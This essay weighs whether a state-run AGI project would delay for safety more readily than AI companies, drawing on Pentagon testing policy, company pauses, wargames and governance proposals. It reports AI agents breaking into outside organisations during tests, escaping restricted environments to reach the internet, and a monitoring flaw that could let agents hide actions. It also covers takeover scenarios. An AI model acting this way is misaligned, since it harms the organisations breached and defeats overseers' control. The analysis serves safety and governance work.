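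The Barrier Removal Board can waive tests, but it is not known which ones it has waived, if any. A later order, Hegseth's 28 September memo on weapons against drones, shows the same approach in more detail. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, he told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. Any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the person who made the request must tell Hegseth's office.

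Officials who fear blame usually find it safer to refuse or to wait. These rules reverse that by recording who made each refusal and limiting how long officials can take to respond. This may well save lives in drone defence, because an unprotected base is in danger every day. Hegseth also kept some safeguards, and a service may skip a safety review only if another service has already examined the same system for the same use. But if a government applied the rules to an AGI project, a person who doubted an alignment test would have to justify the doubt in writing, and would have more to explain than the person who approved the next training run.

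### Staff for safety and the treatment of objectors

The best evidence of results concerns staffing at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic trials and reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Congress created the office in 1983, after complaints that the services were too lenient with their own weapons. On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found duplicated work, and he expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

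The services still run their own tests, and a smaller office could in principle do the essential work. But the office was valuable because it was independent of the people who want the weapon, and the weapons programmes suggest that such independence matters more than the number of tests. Hegseth made the cut seven months before he published his AI strategy, so it was not a reaction to a rival's progress in AI. But it left fewer independent testers by the time he ordered a rapid increase in systems to test.

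Even fewer staff oversee responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of the executive branch, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The department was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division helps projects follow six principles from a 2021 memo, including verifying systems and monitoring them in use.

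GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. Most had taken at least first steps to apply the principles, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it entered service. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, the share of all projects with unaligned requirements could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and the principles are not binding. Nobody asked the same questions before Hegseth's strategy, so the survey cannot show that the strategy caused any of this.

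These figures support the critics' account more than the view that the state will be careful. The department kept its principles and most of its procedures but did not provide enough people to carry them out. The evidence is less direct for alignment. An office of three people could not examine a frontier model for hidden aims, but a full staff of ten probably couldn't either. The memorandum also assigns the main work on testing methods to the NSA and the intelligence agencies, whose staffing for it is not public.

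Little is known about how the agencies treat their own employees who object to an AI system. The public cases involve a company, which could afford to sue. An analyst or a test engineer would not have the money to do so, and often could not discuss the matter outside a secure building.

Congress has begun to write some limits into law. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval the next month. A statutory rule would have a practical advantage over the Pentagon's own policies because the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

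## How AI companies and other governments have handled the same choice

The Pentagon's recent record is worse than that of Rickover's Naval Reactors, but a national AGI project would take over from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their records are the more relevant comparison. Whether such a project would make development more careful depends partly on what these companies do when safety and schedule conflict. In 2026 they had to choose between the two several times, mostly in public.

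### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous models, since 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company known for its concern about safety was therefore using the argument that critics expect from a defence department.

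The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on competitors. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a LessWrong post that imagines a future crisis at the company, quotes the appendix as requiring Anthropic to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it holds a lead. The requirement ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or when it no longer has a lead. Anthropic would therefore behave much like the leader in the basic race model, whose caution also depends on how far ahead it is. If its lead were two months, it would be required to delay for at most two months, however bad its test results were.

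Anthropic also controls the policy itself. After the February version, the company made four more revisions by 8 July. Some may have made the policy stricter, but none required an outsider's consent. SUBSAFE's rules are harder to change because the Navy manager responsible for the schedule cannot grant a waiver alone.

### Break-ins during testing

By late September, four American developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic searched the records of 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Meta's model hacked one company after a testing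 firm set up the test incorrectly. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

These incidents are evidence of haste. The companies tested how well their models could hack before making sure that the models could not reach the internet. OpenAI admits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. This does not prove that competition caused the mistakes, since a company without rivals might also have set up a test badly. But four companies made similar mistakes within months, so the problem was not limited to one careless team.

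Outsiders were able to investigate OpenAI and publish what they found. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report on the Hugging Face incident in August. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

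The nearest equivalent at the Pentagon is GAO's survey of ten AI projects, for which GAO mostly had to rely on what officials told it. But GAO has a legal right to information from federal agencies, whereas METR could see OpenAI's systems only because the company let it in.

### What the companies stopped

The companies paused work several times between the Hugging Face incident and early December. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

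| Company and date | Trigger | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models' break-ins during tests | Some reinforcement learning environments and inessential training | Several weeks |
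| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Its researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not announced |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

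The companies themselves made all these decisions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause without waiting for Anthropic, its closest rival, which had insisted days earlier that its own precautions were good enough to carry on.

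OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay. It estimated that its expanded monitoring system, one part of the alignment tax, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If the system raises its most serious kind of alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Hegseth's September memo on drone defence put the burden on the other side, requiring an official who refuses a request to explain why. The rules deal with different risks, since the Pentagon was arming bases against a daily threat and OpenAI was training a model, but OpenAI's kind of rule is better for ambiguous evidence of misalignment.

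An incident on 20 September tested the new precautions. An agent that was supposed to be offline found a way to contact an outside chatbot. An automatic shut-off failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed.

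OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all the other work. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI had announced the wider pause on 25 September, so some of the work may have stopped for as little as six days.

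The pause was short but useful. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. The company repaired the flaws before restarting. But Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, had asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or patch the problem and resume as fast as possible (Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026)). A company can strengthen its barriers without learning why an agent tried to escape. Exame also quotes OpenAI as saying that it would not resume training the model involved, which suggests that the company did not regard the barriers as the whole problem.

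OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a more encouraging example of how warnings reach decision-makers. According to KTVU, it followed safety concerns that the company's own researchers had raised. The people who worked on the model persuaded executives to hold back a finished product, whereas the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch never reached the NASA officials who gave the final order.

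Anthropic's suspension in August is less well documented. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic froze some of its training environments, paused inessential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Anthropic's post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, puts the pause at several weeks.

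### How much the pauses cost

All the pauses with known lengths were shorter than the few months' lead that a top company might hope to have. A company that cared a great deal about winning could have accepted a pause of two or even six weeks and still expected to compete for first place. None of these companies is yet known to have accepted a delay that it expected would make it lose the race.

Anthropic's November delay will also slow its progress less than it may seem. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press. At that rate, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it used to, even if all progress stopped for six weeks.

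The company's rule about using new models for research shows the effect of competition more clearly. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of even the shorter period. Anthropic may have practical reasons for starting with a trial, but the gap is also what one would expect if competition limits how cautious a company can be on its own.

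Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Hegseth had roughly halved the Pentagon's independent testing office. The changes went in opposite directions, but we cannot compare the shares of staff affected without knowing how many people Anthropic employs on each kind of work.

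The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks and whose shares had already fallen well below their early peak. Still, the rise counts against the simple claim that companies answerable to shareholders cannot accept delays.

### Companies ask for a slowdown

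In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He argued that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and might soon improve faster than people could understand it. He also warned that a swarm as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

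Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He thinks researchers now have plenty to study. In his view, even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger; six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that time.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. A merged national project would not have this problem, which is an argument for state control.

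Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei on slowing down, but President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The companies and the president had seen the same incidents in the same months, so this is the closest thing to a direct comparison between them. It concerns the president's policy rather than an agency's conduct, but a security agency running a national project would answer to that president.

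Companies also give up less by making statements than they would by pausing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. A general slowdown would help whoever was ahead. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. His objection applies less to the November delay, since Anthropic held itself back while its rivals were free to continue.

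Amodei also accepts an important part of the case for racing. In his November essay, he writes that a full stop would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Pentagon official could make the same argument, so replacing a company with an agency might strengthen the fear of China but would not introduce it.

On the day of that essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The leading companies have therefore continued to ask for restraint since October. OpenAI has also resumed training, and Anthropic plans to resume in January if it is satisfied with its progress.

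### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is a state body with security ties that supports open research. The government set it up in 2023, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sat on the advisory board of the taskforce from which it grew. In 2025 the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and gave more weight to crime, cyber-attacks and weapons, but alignment stayed on its agenda.

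The institute tests models from the leading companies, often before release, and publishes many of its results. It has given away its testing software so that other researchers can repeat or criticise its work. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million and offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million. Its researchers also study how to keep control of a model that might be working against its overseers.

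The institute can consult people with clearances and withhold details that would help an attacker, while publishing enough for other scientists to judge its methods. This counts against the strongest claim about secrecy, that involving the security services must cut alignment research off from outside review.

But the institute tests companies' models and has no AGI project of its own, so any delay it recommended would affect a company's schedule. It does not compete with a foreign institute to release a model, and its leaders would not lose their posts because China trained a better one. It also depends on companies for access and has no legal power to stop a release, so it resembles the doctors at Trinity more than Rickover's representatives. Its funding arrangements are a further weakness, since Anthropic, whose models it tests, is among the Alignment Project's backers.

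Britain's Ministry of Defence would be a closer counterpart to the Pentagon. Its 2024 directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, makes named senior officers responsible for the risks of AI systems, but the ministry has published little about how well they do this. Like the Pentagon, it mainly uses models that other organisations have trained.

### What Chinese sources say about control

Chinese officials talk about keeping AI under control at least as often as American ones do. An official ethics code from 2021 says people should be able to suspend an AI system's operation at any time. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in 2023, says AI should always remain under human control. A national standards committee's 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework* warns that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and seek power over people. This warning is closer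 to alignment researchers' concerns than anything in the definitions in Trump's memorandum.

These civilian documents set few requirements that anyone could enforce against the armed forces. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model the military develops for its own use.

Chinese diplomats have applied the idea of control to weapons, but narrowly. In United Nations talks, China has described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its task, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed what people expected of it. The last feature is close to the fear of losing control of an AGI. But read literally, the definition covers only weapons with all five features, so China could keep a highly autonomous weapon outside it by adding an off-switch.

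Chinese military writers disagree about how much human control to keep. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, described their early debates in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). Some officers expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who led the military's science and technology commission, warned that those who did not disrupt would be disrupted. Kania thought China might be more willing than the United States to remove people from decisions, partly because its forces struggled to recruit and train skilled personnel.

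In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese articles in which defence experts complained of poor data and inadequate testing, among other problems. The Communist Party also has a political reason to distrust autonomous systems, because it insists on absolute command of the army. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that researchers at a Chinese military college had let an AI system act as supreme commander in simulated battles, but had confined it to the laboratory because only the Party may command real forces.

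The Party's wish for control gives its leaders a strong reason to forbid a system from giving certain orders, but it may not lead to alignment research. Like the American commanders discussed earlier, the leaders could mistake a system that obeys in ordinary use for one that will always obey.

Less is known about what the Chinese armed forces do. Procurement notices show them seeking AI for planning, surveillance and unmanned vehicles, including systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There is no public evidence that the military is training its own frontier model. China doesn't publish anything like GAO's reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether officers run the tests that their colleagues recommend.

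China's conduct abroad is also inconclusive. At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles, but China did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the declaration. Alberto recounts that when Amodei proposed his slowdown in September, the *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve an American monopoly. That reaction may reflect distrust of the United States more than China's view of the danger.

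### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made this promise in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to join them. The Lima statement is the clearest case of the United States and China accepting the same limit on military AI.

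The promise sacrifices some speed. A leader may have only minutes to respond to a report of incoming missiles, and a machine could respond faster. Two rival governments with large security establishments still agreed that this decision was too dangerous to automate for the sake of speed. Their agreement is evidence against critics' view that such institutions always choose the faster system.

The statement is fairly easy to explain, because it protects the leaders' authority as well as everyone's safety, and no president wants to give up the most important decision he can make. Under it, AI can still help detect an attack, recommend a response and choose targets, and a person who has five minutes to accept or reject its advice may have little control. The governments did not agree to any inspections, and neither could easily verify what the other had installed in its command centres.

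An agreement about AGI would have to limit something more useful to both sides. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches doesn't require a government to give up any warheads, but delaying a training run would mean giving up some progress. The rival would also need to know that the delay was real. The United States and China have since taken a smaller step towards sharing such information with a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not oblige anyone to stop training.

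### Why companies and agencies are hard to compare

The companies' record in 2026 is better than critics of commercial AI might have expected, and their record on pauses is better than anything the Pentagon has published. However, most of the pauses came after the companies' own models had broken into computer systems. Anthropic's November delay is the exception, but it followed months of bad publicity. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters that month, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

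As far as outsiders know, no security agency has had to decide whether to stop training a frontier model of its own. An agency might have stopped too after an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It can order an investigation without worrying about a share sale, and such a visible failure would have given officials who feared blame a reason to stop. After the loss of the submarine Thresher, the Navy made reforms that lasted much longer than a two-week pause.

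A break-in by an AI model would be less likely to become public if the model came from a secret project. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the event to itself. If a classified model escaped and broke into a foreign network, the victim might never learn who had done it or might have reasons to stay silent. Officials might even see the break-in as proof of a useful capability, and nobody outside the agency would be pressing them to treat it as a warning.

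## What wargames, surveys and expert interviews show

Researchers have run games in which players must choose between delaying an AGI for safety and keeping their lead. They have also asked experts how to design a project that would stop in time.

### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 games of Intelligence Rising. Three of the researchers helped create the game and ran these sessions between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team can take two policy actions of its own invention and chooses which AI research to fund. Teams make their choices without seeing each other's, and can keep some of them secret. A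 facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

The teams race towards "radically transformative AI", a category that includes AGI. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe. In almost every game, the facilitator first asked the team outright whether it wanted to wait. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern. If all 43 games had reached this choice, we could be 95 per cent confident that similar players would delay in fewer than about 7 per cent of games.

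Before that point, at least one team had championed safety in almost every game, and the companies had spent much of their time persuading governments that it mattered. The companies then put most of their research into capability and turned to the missing safety work just before deployment.

The governments' behavior in the games gives some support to the case for state control. Players portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, especially near the end, and China as at least as careful as the United States. Nationalization gave the best chance of a good ending, particularly when an international agreement supported it, because a single authority could coordinate the work. But only a few games went this way, and deception wrecked some of those agreements too. The American government rarely chose full nationalization. More often it formed a partnership in which it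 protected the company and the company kept the final decision to deploy.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AGI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one was cheating. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from reaching AGI. Some teams did pause well before AGI to check that their systems were safe, and those games frequently ended better.

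Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe these patterns with words such as "often" and "a few" instead of counting them. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied partly on memory.

### How the rules shape the result

Some of the racing comes from the way the game works. Teams often reach transformative AI on the last turn, when waiting gains them nothing because there is no later turn in which to use a safer system. A real project could wait three months and then carry on. The designers also made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, to surprise the players.

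The rules also influence how governments behave. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the governments' slowness is partly an assumption of the game. An American team that tries to nationalize a company may have to pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or the courts, so it is unsurprising that full nationalization was more common in China.

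The players were also unlike the people who would run a national project. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. Most of the others were for universities, training courses, think tanks and companies. No games were listed as being for government departments or armed services, though three were for "other" groups. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and none in China, so the careful Chinese government in these games mainly reflects how Western players imagine it.

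None of the players waited, however, and their background makes that result harder to dismiss. They generally knew more about AI than the public did, and many worked on its risks or were training to, so they should have been more willing to wait than an average official. But the game may have made them less cautious, because a bad dice roll harms nobody and players who have spent hours on a game want to see how it ends.

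The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 tabletop exercises in preparing its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In its games, one person plays the AI systems and can pursue aims that the other players don't know about. This represents deception better than a dice roll because the others have to look for signs of it, but the result depends heavily on how that person plays. The published scenario has two endings. In both, a committee of company and government officials sees evidence that the company's newest model may be misaligned. The committee narrowly votes to carry on in one ending and to slow down in the other. The AI Futures Project chose both results, so the scenario illustrates the decision but doesn't show how a real committee would vote.

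Role-play can still reveal what a person working alone would miss. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which describes an early version of Intelligence Rising after 30 events, recommends the method for identifying critical decisions and gaps in research. The games have identified deployment as one such decision, because players who had consistently argued for safety stopped acting on it at that point.

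### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has recruited people with more government experience. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours on a crisis that unfolds over two turns. The players usually act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a course of action to the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They represent the interests of their assigned post but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

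Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the exercise closest to the question of speed and safety. Two later reports involve more senior officials but concern the misuse of AI: *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) and *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

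| Exercise | Runs | Players | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, then an American company says it has got there and asks for help |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 10 to 16 per run | A huge cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in all, including senior officials | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic |
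| Germany, the Netherlands and France | 3 | 15 to 20 senior officials per run | Criminals or other attackers misuse AI |

Players in Two Moonshots disagreed about whether to race. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared a threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. They had all read the same briefings and were advising the same president as members of the National Security Council, so their role did not determine their position. A real council might be less divided, because the president chooses its members and can replace those who disagree, whereas the players could bring their own opinions to their roles.

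Some players also believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage that others could not overcome. They favoured a more aggressive response, which Predd and colleagues say would have meant "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. The same belief that justifies creating a national AGI project also makes waiting for its safety checks look too risky.

The players in Robot Insurgency began with an unexplained attack and learned about a week later, in game time, that AI agents had escaped control. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. There was a similar gap in July 2026 between Hugging Face detecting an intrusion and OpenAI announcing that its own agents were responsible. A security agency that mistook its AI system's first disobedience for a Chinese attack might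 speed up the project that had caused it.

Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND wanted to learn what information, capabilities and plans officials would ask for in a crisis, which a handful of runs can show. It put off looking for trends until it had many more runs of each scenario.

With enough runs, RAND could test the dispute over security agencies more directly. It could tell half the groups that the defence department ran an AGI project and the other half that a company did, then give every group the same ambiguous test results and intelligence about China. If 50 per cent of one set of groups and 20 per cent of the other chose to delay, about 40 groups of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. But the experiment would measure how people think each institution ought to behave, which may differ from what they would do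 after ten years inside it.

### What officers say about AI they do not trust

Surveys can at least reach people who have spent years inside these institutions. In *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, describes his survey of officers studying at American war colleges. He asked them about military AI with different amounts of human oversight and found that they could support adopting a system without trusting it.

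Some officers evidently think that an unreliable weapon is better than none. This weakens the argument, made by defenders of state control, that militaries will be cautious because soldiers reject weapons they cannot rely on. However, Lushenko's questions were about weapons and did not cover alignment or whether to delay training a model.

Researchers could measure the trade-off by putting Aschenbrenner's dilemma to the officers in a survey. They would describe an ambiguous alignment test and a possible three-month delay, and tell different groups that China was one month, six months or two years behind. If the officers became less willing to wait as the gap narrowed, the rival's progress would be affecting how they judged the same safety evidence. Comparing their answers with those of company staff would show whether military service made any difference. The answers would still be only a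 rough guide to how people would act, because respondents would not face the consequences of waiting.

### Two reports on a national project

Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that has advised the US government on AI risks, interviewed specialists from AI laboratories, intelligence work and special forces for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). The Harrises weigh the need to control a superintelligent system against an "imperative for speed". They are particularly worried that China could spy on or sabotage the data centres. A project that waited for perfect security might lose its lead, but rushing might let China steal the model or lead to a loss of control over it.

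The interviewees are well placed to judge how an enemy would break into a building or a computer network, but nobody has comparable experience of controlling a superintelligence. Such interviews are therefore better evidence about theft than about alignment, and a project that relied on them might take precautions mostly against intruders.

Barnett and Scher (2025) put alignment first in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. They list about 400 research questions and compare four ways governments might respond to AI. In their ratings, "lock-in" means a harmful situation the world cannot escape, such as a stable global dictatorship.

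| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, moving AGI from companies to the state would make misuse less likely and war more likely, and the risk of losing control would remain high. Barnett and Scher accept that a central project could impose safeguards on everyone in it, but they expect it to start an arms race. The ratings are their own judgements, and they think building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. Someone who thought alignment was easier would probably rate both the project and the companies as less dangerous.

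Their questions are useful even to people who reject the ratings. One is how a national project could measure its lead. The other is what plan would let it either build an aligned system or safely notice that its approach was too dangerous. Without an answer to the second question, an official with full authority to stop the project would not know when to do so.

### Whether design can protect a safety gate

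Hastings-Woodhouse drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, though she does not say how many. She proposes seven safety features: channels for warnings and dissent, pause protocols, an independent board, audit and risk monitoring, a division for intelligence and crisis planning, a project to verify treaties, and limits on AI systems that do AI research. She wants the United States to stop authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI but also to keep the option of abandoning the race, so each feature has to work even when a president or commander would prefer to continue.

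**Pause protocols.** A junior researcher who saw signs of imminent danger could stop a training run at once by going to one designated colleague. That colleague would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same colleague because the data centre would have no connection to outside networks.

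A commander could undermine the power to halt training by giving it to a compliant colleague or by treating every halt as sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that real sabotage is a danger and considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. The rules for ending a pause matter more. She would require approval from more senior people to continue a pause the longer it lasts. If training restarted whenever nobody gave that approval, a commander could end a pause by doing nothing. She also wants any restart to require a supermajority vote of the board, which would protect the pause much better because training would stay stopped until the board approved a restart.

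The project would need approval from a civilian board before it first trained a model, trained it further, used it internally, or gave it access to more systems or computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to have more power than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but may reject. Her proposed board would most resemble the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can make binding rules for civilian reactors.

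The obvious way to override such a board is to dismiss its members. President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. Congress could forbid dismissal without good cause, but a dismissed member would have to sue to enforce that protection, and a lawsuit can easily take longer than a training run.

The voting rule could offer quicker protection. Suppose a run needed four votes from the board's five seats. If the president dismissed two members who objected, the remaining three could not approve anything. If the law also banned temporary appointments, the president would have to get replacements through the Senate. But if the law instead required the votes of four-fifths of the members then in office, the remaining three could approve the run the same day.

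A president might also try to bypass the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, though she admits that the line between them is unclear. The White House could classify the use of an untested model for intelligence work as a strategic decision, or start a second project that the law did not mention. Congress could make this harder by applying the law to every training run above a certain size, whoever conducted it. Congress could also repeal the law in a crisis, but the president would need its votes. The Pentagon's internal rules are easier to set aside, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive them without asking Congress.

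Hastings-Woodhouse models dissent channels on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which three people, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review a technical disagreement, and the objector can appeal. But if only five people in a secret project have seen a test result, having someone else argue the case will not hide the objector's identity for long.

A commander could not easily overrule the panel's reasoning, but could remove the objector by withdrawing their security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Later rules forbid officials to use clearances to punish whistleblowers, though an employee may find the motive hard to prove. Existing whistleblower laws also may not protect people who use dissent channels, so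 Hastings-Woodhouse asks Congress to make that protection explicit.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have one team estimate the risk and other people decide what to do about it, because people who must weigh a danger against the benefits of going ahead may unintentionally bias their estimate of the danger. A commander could not waive an estimate but could easily find an expert who believed a lower one, because there is no established method for making such forecasts. The board could limit this by deciding, before it saw any results, the highest acceptable risk and whose estimate would count.

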